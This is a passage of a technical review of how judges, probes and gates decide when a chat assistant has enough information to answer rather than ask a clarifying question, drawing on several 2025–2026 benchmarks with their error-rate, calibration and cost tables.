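| Gemini-3-Flash | 40.5 | 27.0 | 29.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 38.0 | 29.0 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 27.5 | 23.3 | 5.5 |

On the logic problems, the models that rarely stopped too soon usually asked too much. As judges, they would give few false yeses but many false noes. The ranking of models also depends on the task, since GPT-5 did far better than Gemini-3.1-Pro on logic and far worse on genes. On math word problems with three missing quantities, GPT-5-mini collected enough information in every conversation in the harder of two sets and never asked for more. A builder therefore can't assume that an error rate measured on one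 task will hold on another.

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests for the same two errors in open-ended conversations. A model *under-clarifies* when it answers but the benchmark's reference action is to ask, and *over-clarifies* when it asks but the reference action is to answer. The benchmark starts from 1,020 ambiguous requests, such as "Help me write a report", each followed by a clarifying question. A simulated user then replies in one of six ways. The model should answer after a precise reply or a refusal to say more, and ask again after a reply that is vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong.

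Luo and colleagues report accuracy for each kind of reply. Subtracting those figures from 100 gives the two error rates.

| Error rate (%) | Under-clarified, average of four kinds of unclear reply | Over-clarified after a precise reply | Over-clarified after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.9 | 63.2 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.2 | 51.3 | 85.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.7 | 29.6 | 61.0 |
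| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.4 | 51.7 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.2 | 30.0 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.3 | 30.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26.4 | 6.2 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4 | 32.0 | 50.9 |
| o3 | 31.8 | 44.1 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.5 | 3.4 | 27.1 |

Eight of the ten models asked again after a precise reply more often than they answered after an unclear one. These rates only partly support Luo and colleagues' conclusion that models consistently answer too early.

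Their conclusion relies partly on a fall in accuracy as conversations get longer. For o3, accuracy was 71.8% on the first turn and 46.1% on the second. But multiplying 71.8% by 64.2%, o3's average accuracy after the user's reply, also gives 46.1%. The same calculation comes within a percentage point of the second-turn figure for all ten models. The second-turn figures therefore seem to count a conversation as correct only if the model was right on both turns. If so, the fall doesn't mean that the model's judgment got worse.

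The benchmark's reference actions are also debatable. One precise reply may not be enough to write a good report, so some of the extra questions could be reasonable. After a refusal, the model should answer because no more information is coming, even though it still hasn't been told enough. A judge that considers only sufficiency would correctly return "no", and the gate would wrongly make the model ask again. The gate needs a separate rule for users who can't or won't say more.

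In ClarifyMT-Bench, Llama-3.1-8B asked again after about half of the precise replies, and after 87% of them when the prompt told it to reason step by step. Its performance also collapsed when it acted as its own judge in *Found in Conversation*. The tasks differ, but both results suggest that this model can judge a conversation incomplete far too often.

### A correct answer and the only possible answer

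A judge can estimate whether an answer is right or whether the information is enough to establish it, and the two can differ widely. On logic problems with three missing facts, Qwen3-30B-Thinking had enough information in 27.5% of conversations but gave the right answer in 61.8%, because the problems ask whether Alice has a trait and a guess is often correct.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, compared a score for each. In both cases the model first proposes an answer. It then has to choose between "True" and "False" for a statement about that answer, and the score is the probability it gives to "True":

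- P(TRUE): the proposed answer is correct.
- P(SUFFICIENT): the information so far establishes that the proposed answer is the only correct one.

Suppose the task is to guess a city, and the clues so far are that it is inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia. A model that guesses Bogor, in Indonesia, may be right, but P(SUFFICIENT) should still be low because many other cities fit the clues. A gate that used P(SUFFICIENT) would have to draft an answer at every turn and hide it from the user, because the measure requires a proposed answer. MediQ's confidence ratings are closer to P(TRUE) than to P(SUFFICIENT).

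Zhang and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on fixed dialogues that added one clue per turn. To measure calibration, they grouped the turns by how far through the dialogue they came and compared average confidence with accuracy in each of the *B* groups:

- calibration error = (|accuracy₁ − confidence₁| + … + |accuracy_B − confidence_B|) / *B*

In the city game, P(SUFFICIENT) had a lower error than P(TRUE) on all four models. The largest difference was for Llama-3.1-70B, where the error was 80.0 points with P(TRUE) and 5.3 with P(SUFFICIENT). In the twenty questions game, P(SUFFICIENT) did better on three models and slightly worse on Qwen2.5-72B.

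These figures compare the score with accuracy, not with whether the model had been told enough. Llama-3.1-70B guessed the right city only 18.6% of the time, so any score that stayed low would have been fairly close to its accuracy. In a second, more informative test, the researchers replaced a useful clue with an empty exchange, such as "Is this a valid hint?" followed by "Yes." The table shows how the average scores in the city game changed.

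| Change in score (points) | P(TRUE), empty exchange | P(TRUE), real clue | P(SUFFICIENT), empty exchange | P(SUFFICIENT), real clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +11.8 | +9.7 | +1.7 | +9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.0 | +7.0 | −11.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −3.8 | +10.3 | −21.3 | +4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +14.6 | +29.3 | −11.8 | −13.0 |

P(TRUE) rose substantially on two models after an exchange that contained no information, so a gate based on it might open merely because the conversation had gone on longer. P(SUFFICIENT) never rose by more than two points after such an exchange, but it sometimes fell, and a drop of 21 points could close a gate after a harmless remark. The earlier clues were still there, so the evidence was as sufficient as before, though Zhang and colleagues regard the drops as a sensible penalty for useless turns. With Qwen2.5-72B, P(SUFFICIENT) fell even after a real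 clue.

The format of the conversation also affected the score. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B a summary of the clues from twenty questions instead of the dialogue, its accuracy stayed about the same, but its average P(SUFFICIENT) fell from 63.1 to 13.2. A builder who switches the judge from dialogues to summaries would have to choose the threshold again.

### Noticing a gap but answering anyway

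A correct judgment is useful only if the system acts on it. Gu and colleagues gave two reasoning models incomplete questions in math, science, history and medicine. Another LLM read each model's reasoning to see whether it had noticed that something was missing. They then calculated how often a model that had noticed the gap also declined to answer:

- abstention at detection = questions where the model noticed the gap and abstained / questions where it noticed the gap

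They call the difference between noticing and abstaining the *detection-to-abstention gap*.

| Incomplete questions (%) | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Abstention at detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, default | 45.3 | 18.6 | 41.1 |
| The same, told to check for missing information | 56.5 | 52.7 | 93.3 |
| The same, trained with Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, default | 52.9 | 21.1 | 40.0 |
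| The same, told to check for missing information | 72.8 | 65.8 | 90.4 |
| The same, trained with Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 99.3 |

By default, both models answered about 60% of the questions they had identified as incomplete, which supports using an enforced gate. If a program had withheld the answer whenever the DeepSeek model detected a gap, the model's abstention rate would have risen from 18.6% to 45.3% without any improvement in its ability to detect gaps.

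Enforcement can't help with gaps the model never notices, which were about half of the gaps in this study. It also adds less when the prompt is good, because models told to check for missing information noticed gaps only 4 to 7 points more often than they abstained. The main results give detection rates only for incomplete questions. A model may raise similar doubts about complete ones, and a gate that acted on every doubt would then block good answers.

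Judge-Then-Solve trains a model to apply the same idea in one pass. The model begins its reasoning with a verdict, "answerable" or "unanswerable", and then either solves the problem or stops. Training rewards replies that match the verdict, but no outside program enforces it. The drawback is that the two models, which originally answered every complete question, declined 7.6% and 5.3% of them after training.

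Huang and colleagues tested enforcement more directly, on logic problems with three missing facts. If the model answered before asking three questions, they rejected the answer and told it to ask again. After three questions it could answer at any point, even if it had asked about the wrong things.

| 400 conversations per model | Had enough information, normal rules (%) | Had enough, early answers rejected (%) | Average turns |
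|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 56.0 | 65.7 | 4.7 → 5.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 27.5 | 53.2 | 3.7 → 4.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B, high effort | 81.8 | 82.5 | 6.5 → 6.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8 | 88.7 | 5.5 → 5.6 |

The two Qwen models improved significantly. The gains for the other two, which already asked more questions, were small enough to be chance.

The rule uses the true number of missing facts, which a deployed gate would not have. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule arguably leaks this number. They also suggest that a rejection signals to the model that its information is insufficient, which may explain why models asked more questions than the rule required. A deployed gate would send the same signal, but sometimes wrongly. Huang and colleagues see the gains as evidence of an ability that correction can bring out, not of good judgment by the models on their own.

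### The case for each kind of judge

A self-judge has information about the assistant that an outside judge lacks. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, first requiring an answer and then allowing it to decline. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as the effect of question difficulty. To test whether confidence causes the behavior, the researchers altered the internal activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B. The share of questions it declined ranged from 66.5% when they lowered its confidence to 7.0% when they raised it.

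These results show that models use their own confidence, but not that they use it well. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer them all. As a result, it gave fewer than half as many correct answers. The prompt encouraged this caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. The questions also tested knowledge rather than the ability to notice that a user had left something out, and a model can be rightly confident in its arithmetic but still overlook a missing quantity.

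A self-judge's prompt may need different wording for different models. When Kumaran and colleagues told models to decline to answer when their confidence was below a stated level, the prompt they used for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma, so they had to try 20 paraphrases to find one to use.

The main argument against a self-judge is that it may share the assistant's blind spots. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *CLAIM*. They flagged a request as unclear when several answers to it differed in meaning, and compared repeated answers from one model with one answer from each of five models.

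| Share of requests (%) | Really needed clarification | Flagged using one model | Flagged using five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IN3 (requests for help with tasks) | 88.0 | 34.3 | 73.2 |
| CLAMBER (general questions) | 50.0 | 31.0 | 61.1 |
| ClariLM-test (synthetic requests) | 61.9 | 53.9 | 77.8 |

A single model tends to make the same assumption each time, so its answers can agree even when the request is unclear. Different models are more likely to make different assumptions, but the five models flagged too many requests as unclear on two of the three datasets.

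An external judge is therefore more independent, but only partly, since the nine judges in Kohli's study made correlated errors. It may also be a poor judge despite being good at the task and scoring well on ordinary benchmarks. Qwen3-30B-Thinking solved 97.6% of a set of logic problems when given every fact, but when three facts were missing and it had to ask for them, it collected enough information in only 27.5% of conversations.

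An external judge can also misjudge what the assistant needs. Huang and colleagues gave several models the same finished games of twenty questions and asked each to name the hidden item. Stronger models succeeded more often, so a conversation can contain enough information for one model to answer correctly but not for another. A judge that is much stronger than the assistant may return a yes too soon, and a weaker one may keep asking for details the assistant doesn't need.

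Neither design was clearly better in the tests in *Found in Conversation*, so a builder has to measure both errors on the intended task, using the assistant that will write the answers.

### Combining disagreement with a verdict

CLAIM, the system that Yang and colleagues developed, combines several models' answers with an explicit judgment:

1. Five different LLMs answer the user's request.
2. A program groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates their entropy, a measure of how much they disagree.
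3. If the entropy is at least 0.45, this check returns "clarify".
4. Separately, a reasoning model reads the request and decides whether important information is missing.
5. If the two checks disagree, another model considers the evidence from both and decides.

If *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy is:

- *E* = −(*p₁* ln *p₁* + *p₂* ln *p₂* + …)

When all five answers agree, *E* is 0. When four agree and one differs, *E* is about 0.50, just above the threshold, so a single different answer triggers "clarify". But agreement doesn't prove that a request is complete. All five models would probably answer "three hours" after the fourth snowball message.

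The two checks disagreed on 28% to 47% of the requests in the three test sets and 52% of those in the training data, so the arbitrating model makes a large share of the decisions.

Yang and colleagues used this procedure to label about 10,000 requests, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on those labels to make the decision in one pass, so the procedure doesn't run while users wait. The table compares models trained on different labels. The first row follows from the share of requests in each dataset that need clarification.

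| Accuracy in deciding whether to ask (%) | ClariLM-test | IN3 | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asking | 61.9 | 88.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 61.4 | 78.7 | 54.9 |
| Trained on entropy labels only | 74.6 | 79.6 | 48.6 |
| Trained on the reasoning model's labels only | 73.4 | 76.9 | 51.4 |
| Trained on the combined labels | 79.6 | 85.2 | 62.0 |
| CLAIM (combined labels, then reinforcement learning) | 81.9 | 87.0 | 65.2 |

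The combined labels did better than either kind alone on all three datasets, so the two checks seem to catch different problems. Deciding whether to ask is still hard. On IN3, CLAIM was slightly less accurate than a system that always asks. On CLAMBER, half of the requests need clarification, so guessing would score 50%, and CLAIM scored 65.2%.

These tests used single messages, and Yang and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work. If a judge had a 65.2% chance of being right at each turn and its errors were independent, it would judge every turn correctly in about 12% of five-turn conversations.

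## Would a perfect judge be enough?

A judge that made no errors would solve only part of the problem, because the assistant would still have to ask a useful question and use the reply. To separate the effect of the judge from that of the assistant, Kamiński and colleagues ran the same assistants with a judge they had trained and with an oracle gate. The oracle raised success by less than 8 points over the trained judge, and one of the four assistants did worse with the oracle than with no gate.

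### The conversations and the simulated user

The benchmark has 423 conversations with 1,661 user turns, each labeled sufficient or insufficient. The tasks are to solve 92 grade-school math problems, write 164 short Python functions, and write 167 sentences from data records. The user gives one fact per turn, in random order. About a fifth of the conversations contain every necessary fact before the last turn, so a judge can't get all the labels right by always waiting for the end.

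When the assistant asks a question, another language model chooses which of the user's remaining facts answers it, and the simulated user sends that fact word for word. A general question gets the next fact in the script. If none fits, the user replies that there are no further details. One person checked 60 of these exchanges and judged 56 correct.

The results depend heavily on whether the user can answer questions. In another version of the test, the user followed the script and couldn't answer them, and the trained judge lowered Granite's success from 58.9% to 49.2% and Qwen's from 75.9% to 59.6%. With the same judge and a user who could answer, Granite's success rose by 8.3 points and Qwen's fell by only 7.1 points.

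### A judge that reads hidden states

As an LLM processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something from those numbers. The probe in this study reads the hidden state at the last token of the conversation, just before the assistant starts its reply. If that state consists of the numbers *h₁* to *h_d*, the probe calculates:

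- score = *w₁h₁* + … + *w_dh_d* + *c*
- probability that something is missing = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*α* × score + *β*))

Training sets the probe's weights *w* and constant *c*, and a second step sets *α* and *β* so that its probabilities match how often something is actually missing. The assistant itself doesn't change. The probe is a separate classifier, like an external judge, but it uses the assistant's own representation of the conversation, as a self-judge does. The operator therefore needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to closed models usually don't provide.

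Kamiński and colleagues first trained probes on single prompts, some of which were impossible to answer. These probes worked well on new prompts of the same kind. A probe trained on one set of math problems with missing quantities scored 0.77 to 0.97 on another such set, where 0.5 is chance. When used to gate single questions, a probe trained on other kinds of question raised the share of correct behavior by 15 to 21 points over the default. A one-line prompt telling the assistant to abstain did 5 to 9 points better than the probe.

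The single-prompt probes failed on conversations. In the middle and late layers, where they had worked best, they scored between 0.20 and 0.55 on three of the four models. Below 0.5, a probe tends to rank complete conversations as more likely to be missing something than incomplete ones. The probes classified the information as sufficient too early in 74% to 98% of conversations, by an average of 1.3 to 2.3 turns. A judge trained on single questions could therefore let a chatbot answer almost immediately, before it has enough information.

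Probes trained on conversations scored 0.925 to 0.935, but much of that came from the structure of the benchmark. Later turns are more likely to be sufficient, and knowing only how far through the conversation a turn came gave a score of 0.934. Among turns with the same number, such as all the third turns, the probes scored 0.76 to 0.86.

A much simpler classifier did about as well. It counted the words in the user's messages, giving more weight to rarer ones and ignoring their order. On turns with the same number, it scored 0.79, while the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81. The hidden states may therefore add little information beyond the user's words. The probes and the word-count classifier could also both rely on patterns specific to these generated conversations, so either might do worse with real users.

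*What Am I Missing?* (2026) uses a probe to predict how often the model would reach the right answer after asking a particular question, and the system uses that prediction to decide whether to ask it. This is closer to estimating the question's value, as CLEAT does, than to judging whether something is missing.

### Three gates for comparison

In the main experiment, each probe judged only conversations it had not been trained on. Kamiński and colleagues compared this probe gate with the oracle gate, the random gate described earlier, and a *position gate*, which has the assistant keep asking until the user has given every fact in the script, including optional ones. All four gates use the same instruction to ask a question, so any difference between them comes from when the assistant asks. Neither the oracle gate, which needs the true labels, nor the position gate, which needs the length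 of the script, could run in a real product.

| Success at the end of the conversation (%) | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Random gate | 51.0 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 58.4 |
| Probe gate | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
| Probe gate, cost-based threshold | 66.9 | 69.0 | 40.7 | 85.6 |
| Oracle gate | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
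| Position gate | 82.0 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 91.5 |

The timing of questions clearly matters, because the probe gate beat the random gate by 14 to 28 points although both asked equally often. When the random gate called for a question, something was missing only 54% to 58% of the time, compared with the 74% to 88% reported earlier for the probe gate. Conversations with the probe gate lasted 0.5 to 1.1 user turns longer on average.

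The threshold derived from costs, described earlier, made little difference for three models but lowered Gemma's success by almost 18 points. Under the formula, a less accurate assistant asks more often. Gemma had the lowest success without a gate, so it may have asked too often.

The oracle makes it possible to split the probe gate's effect into two parts:

- probe gate − no gate = (oracle gate − no gate) + (probe gate − oracle gate)

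The first bracket is the effect of asking at exactly the labeled turns, and the second is the cost of the judge's errors.

| Change in success (points) | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of asking with perfect labels | −4.3 | +8.3 | +15.4 | +5.0 |
| Effect of the judge's errors | −2.8 | 0.0 | −7.6 | −0.8 |
| Total effect of the probe gate | −7.1 | +8.3 | +7.8 | +4.2 |

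For Granite and Ministral, a better judge would have added almost nothing. Gemma would have gained the most, since judging errors removed about half of the possible benefit. For Qwen, asking lowered the score even at the right times, and correcting every judging error would have recovered less than half of the loss. Qwen's 4.3-point loss with the oracle amounts to about 18 conversations, so some of it could be chance.

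These results apply only to a judge that is already fairly good, which the judges in *Found in Conversation* may not have been.

### Why more questions helped

The position gate did best on every model, beating the oracle by 4 to 10 points. The two differ only when the user has given all the necessary facts but still has optional ones to add. At that point, the oracle lets the assistant answer, while the position gate has it keep asking.

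Kamiński and colleagues suggest that asking more persistently can help. There are at least two possible reasons. Some of the facts labeled optional may have helped the assistant, in which case the oracle's labels didn't perfectly match what the assistant needed. Or it may be easier to write one answer at the end than to write an answer and revise it as details arrive. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

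Other studies also found that models stop asking too soon. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested agents that write database queries, varying the number of questions they asked from two to ten. Forcing the agents to ask more questions raised accuracy substantially, but later questions helped less, and some were about unimportant details or details the user couldn't supply. On the MT-InfoSeek benchmark, Huang and colleagues found that models that began with a bad question but kept looking for relevant facts collected enough information almost as often as those that began with a good one.

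### Using the reply

Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the remaining problem is mostly how models use a clarification. The oracle results rule out judging errors as the main cause, but they don't show what goes wrong afterward. The assistant may ask about the wrong thing, misread the reply, or lose track of the task in a longer conversation.

In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) measured the decision and the answer separately. They trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on conversations about company finances, some of which contained ambiguous questions. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification.

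| Ambiguous questions, after training (%) | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for clarification | 68 | 71 |
| Gave the right final answer, if it had asked | 28 | 18 |
| Asked and gave the right final answer | 19 | 13 |

The last row is the product of the other two. If Llama had asked every time and answered equally well afterward, it would have been right only 28% of the time. Su and Healey attribute the low scores to difficulty interpreting the user's reply. But their simulated user gave useful information only when the model's question matched the expected one, so the 28% also reflects badly chosen questions. Both problems would remain even if the model always knew when to ask, and they need different remedies.

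The weak point varies by task. On the MT-InfoSeek logic problems described earlier, the model had more trouble collecting enough information than using it. On the benchmark's medical problems, which are based on diagnostic guidelines, asking questions in the wrong order also lowered accuracy, even when the model eventually had every fact it needed. A judge that checks only whether the facts are present would miss this problem.

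### Do premature answers cause later errors?

The case for a gate also depends on whether early answers damage later ones. In the original sharded benchmark, conversations scored much higher when the assistant made its first attempt later, but that was only a correlation. Kamiński and colleagues found that, with the probe gate, conversations containing a premature answer ended correctly about as often as those without one, within 4 points on every model. The assistant usually revised its answer when the missing facts arrived, as it did in the muffin example.

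This is a correlation too. The gate may have let through answers mainly in easier conversations, which would hide some harm. The conversations also had only three to five scripted turns, so a wrong answer had little time to affect later replies. The position gate's results suggest that waiting may help after all, although that gate changes how many questions the assistant asks as well as when it answers.

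*Composition, Not Conversation* repeated the timing analysis in September 2026 with models that read images and found yet another pattern. The table groups conversations by when the model first committed to an answer and gives the accuracy of its last replies in each group.

| First answer, as a share of the conversation | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 open models | 38.8 | 45.8 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 40.3 |
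| GPT-5.6-Luna | 58.7 | 62.2 | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 86.5 | 82.9 | 82.8 | 83.7 | 85.7 |

For the open models, the latest answers were nearly as bad as the earliest. The researchers think a model that still hasn't answered near the end usually couldn't piece the image together. If so, a problem's difficulty affects both when a model answers and whether it is right, and a timing table can't separate the effect of timing from that of difficulty. Gemini, the strongest of the models, did no worse when it answered early. The researchers call the analysis observational and suggest forcing models to answer at a fixed turn to test for a causal effect.

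### Changing the assistant's earlier replies

Editing a conversation and running it again gives stronger evidence, because the researcher controls what changes. In February 2026, Huang and colleagues replaced the assistant's past replies with a placeholder in the sharded math problems, and accuracy partly recovered. In some of the original conversations, the model had invented a detail and carried it through several turns, or had repeated a faulty argument until it concluded that the problem was impossible.

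They also tested whether the length of the history could explain such errors. In real conversations, an LLM judge had identified 96 replies in which GPT-5.2 carried over an old assumption, piece of code or false fact. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and reran those turns, the judge found none of these errors. This makes length an unlikely cause, but the result was close to guaranteed, because a model can't carry over something that is no longer in the history. It also doesn't show that the new replies were better overall.

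Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in September, in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took 2,973 finished conversations from the sharded benchmark, covering five models and all six tasks. In each, they kept the user's messages, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final reply again.

Removing the models' earlier replies raised the average score from 55.0 to 57.7. Spreading the task over turns had lowered the five models' scores by 13.7 to 22.4 points, so the edit recovered roughly a seventh of the average loss. This small average gain combines large gains and large losses. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the edit turned 50.9% of the failed conversations into successes but 14.7% of the successful ones into failures. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tool calls and fell by 13.3 points on Python code, probably because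 earlier replies often contain code that the model can build on. A gate that blocks early drafts of a program could lower scores in a similar way.

Li and colleagues then removed one reply at a time from 237 conversations that had gone worse than the same task given in one message. In 63.7% of the conversations, there was at least one reply whose removal improved the result. On average, removing a reply helped in 31.5% of cases, made no difference in 57.6% and did harm in 10.8%. The effect barely depended on how close the reply was to the end of the conversation.

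Because these conversations had already gone badly, simply rerunning them might have improved some. The researchers checked this on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, comparing each edited rerun with an unedited one. Changing a single reply still raised the score by an average of 8.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4).

These experiments show that an assistant's earlier replies can cause later failures, but not how many of the harmful replies were premature answers, because the edits also removed questions, explanations and useful work. The user's messages also stayed the same, whereas a real user would have reacted to the edited replies.

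If only some replies do harm, a system can also look for them after something goes wrong. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, give the example of a user who wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and an assistant that records the opposite. Every later suggestion then excludes the right flight. When the user rejects a suggestion, their method, Loci, estimates how likely each recorded constraint is to be wrong:

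- probability that a constraint is wrong = total probability of the options it rules out

Each constraint's probability of being wrong depends on the other constraints and the rejected suggestion. Loci keeps the constraint if this probability is low, asks the user about it if the probability is middling, and deletes it if the probability is high. In free-form conversations in four domains, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns to recover than the best alternative tested. Unlike a gate, it acts only after the user has seen a wrong suggestion.

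### Withholding the question until the end

*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the timing of the answer. Its benchmark, MINT, split 1,035 exam-style cases into pieces and revealed them in order. In one setting, the model received the question and answer options at the start and was told to wait until it had enough information. It could answer at any turn and change its answer later. In the other, the question came only at the end, so the model had nothing to answer before then.

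The table covers the 600 cases from the largest source, for models that gave an answer in at least 98% of them.

| Accuracy (%) | Whole case in one message | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| o4-mini | 95.3 | 76.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0 | 61.4 | 88.8 | 86.0 |
| Med42-70B | 86.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 |
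| Med42-8B | 72.5 | 38.7 | 48.9 | 62.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 46.5 | 31.1 | 29.4 | 39.0 |

Fang and colleagues emphasize the average gap of 20 points across their tests between a model's first answer and its answer when the question comes last. But the first answer uses only part of the case, so it would be less accurate even if answering early did not make later answers worse. Comparing the last two columns is a better test of that effect, because the model has seen the whole case in both.

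For GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and GPT-OSS-20B, those columns differ by less than 3 points, and GPT-OSS-20B did slightly better with the question first. These models answered too early but recovered. GPT-5-mini changed a wrong answer to a right one in 20.0% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in only 1.7%. The two Med42 models and OLMo-2-7B ended 10 to 14 points lower when they could answer early. Med42-70B answered especially early, in 99.9% of cases before it had received any information about the patient.

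Early answers may not fully explain the difference for the weaker models. When the question comes first, a model also has the answer options throughout, which could affect how it reads the evidence. The prompt also told a model that had already answered to repeat its previous choice whenever it decided to wait, which may have encouraged it to stick with a mistake.

In a separate test, Fang and colleagues changed when GPT-5-mini first answered by moving the patient's laboratory results. When the results came on the second of ten turns, the model first answered on that turn in 75.0% of cases. When they came on the fifth or tenth turn, it did so in 13.9% and 8.3% of cases. Its final accuracy was similar with early, middle and late results, at 95.1%, 94.3% and 96.8%. The timing figures seem to come from only a few dozen cases, but the pattern fits the table, since prompting this model to answer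 sooner had little effect on its final answer.

A gate may therefore improve final accuracy more for weak models than for strong ones, provided the weak model can ask useful questions and use the replies. With a strong model, the gate may mainly protect users who act on the first answer. GPT-5-mini's first diagnosis was wrong in almost a quarter of the cases, and a patient who stopped reading there would miss the correction.

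## What does the gate cost in computation and in users' time?

A gate adds a judging call to every turn. The call takes very little computation with a small judge and can take a fair amount with a large one, but a single unnecessary question can easily take more of the user's time than either call.

### Tokens for the judge to read

Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. Suppose each turn gives the judge L new tokens, mostly the user's message and the assistant's previous reply. The judge rereads the whole conversation each time, so over N turns it processes:

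- extra input tokens = L + 2L + … + NL = L × N(N + 1) / 2

Five turns of 200 tokens add 3,000 tokens, and twenty turns add 42,000, so four times as many turns add 14 times as many tokens. Two hundred tokens per turn is realistic but on the low side. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen and colleagues measured averages of 975 to 1,905 tokens for ungated conversations of a little over five turns, or about 185 to 355 per turn.

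A 100-token judging prompt adds another 500 tokens over five turns. A judge that reads only the user's messages, at 50 tokens each, would process just 750 tokens of conversation, but it might misread short replies.

### Prices for a small and a large judge

On OpenAI's price list from late September 2026, GPT-6 Luna, a small model that could serve as an external judge, costs $0.10 per million input tokens. GPT-6 Astra, a much larger model that could judge its own conversations, costs $10.

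Caching can reduce the cost of a self-judge. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. With Astra, storing new text costs $12.50 per million tokens, and rereading stored text costs $1.

A self-judge can reuse the assistant's cached conversation only if both prompts begin identically, so the builder has to put the judging instructions at the end. The self-judge in *Found in Conversation* had its own system prompt, which normally comes first. A judge built that way can't share the assistant's cache, but it can keep its own and add each new message to it.

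The table gives the cost of the judge's input for 1,000 conversations of five 200-token turns, with a 100-token judging prompt and an assistant that already uses caching. The last row uses Anthropic's price of $0.25 per million tokens for rereading stored text with Claude Mythos 5.1, another large model.

| Judge | Conversation | Judging prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, no cache | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
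| GPT-6 Astra, no cache | $30.00 | $5.00 | $35.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra, separate cache | $14.50 | $1.65 | $16.15 |
| GPT-6 Astra, assistant's cache | $3.00 | $5.00 | $8.00 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, assistant's cache | $0.75 | $5.00 | $5.75 |

When the judge shares the assistant's cache, most of the judge's cost comes from its instructions. These come after the conversation in the prompt, so the provider charges the full rate for them at every turn. Shortening them is the easiest way to save money.

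The stored text also expires. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, sets a minimum cache life of 30 minutes for that model and later ones. Anthropic offers storage for five minutes or one hour. If the user replies after the cache expires, the next call may have to process the whole conversation again at a higher rate. Providers may also set a minimum length for caching, and a conversation this short could fall below it.

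A one-token verdict at each turn adds only $0.25 per 1,000 conversations with Astra. Asking the judge to write its reasons costs much more, because output tokens are five times as expensive as input tokens. At 200 tokens per turn, the reasons would add $50 with Astra and $0.50 with Luna. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists "low" as the lowest reasoning setting, so a builder may have to pay the output rate for some reasoning even when asking for a one-word verdict.

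### The delay before a reply

The assistant can't start until the judge has finished, so the user waits longer for the first word. Chen and colleagues mention delay as a drawback of methods that add steps without training the model, but they don't report how long their gates took.

Suppose the judge takes 0.4 seconds to begin its output and then writes 100 tokens per second. A one-word verdict delays the reply by about 0.4 seconds, and adding 200 tokens of reasons would raise the delay to about 2.4 seconds. Users in a text chat can easily overlook the shorter delay but not the longer one, which recurs at every turn.

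A builder can reduce the delay by running the judge and the assistant at the same time and holding back the draft until the judge gives its verdict, but the operator then pays for drafts that the user never sees.

### Cheaper ways to get a verdict

A readiness label, as in PROMPT-SELFCHECK, avoids the second reading because the assistant writes the label at the start of its normal reply. If each label takes four tokens, the labels for five-turn conversations with Astra cost $1 per 1,000 conversations, plus the cost of a longer system prompt. At 100 tokens per second, each label delays the answer by 0.04 seconds.

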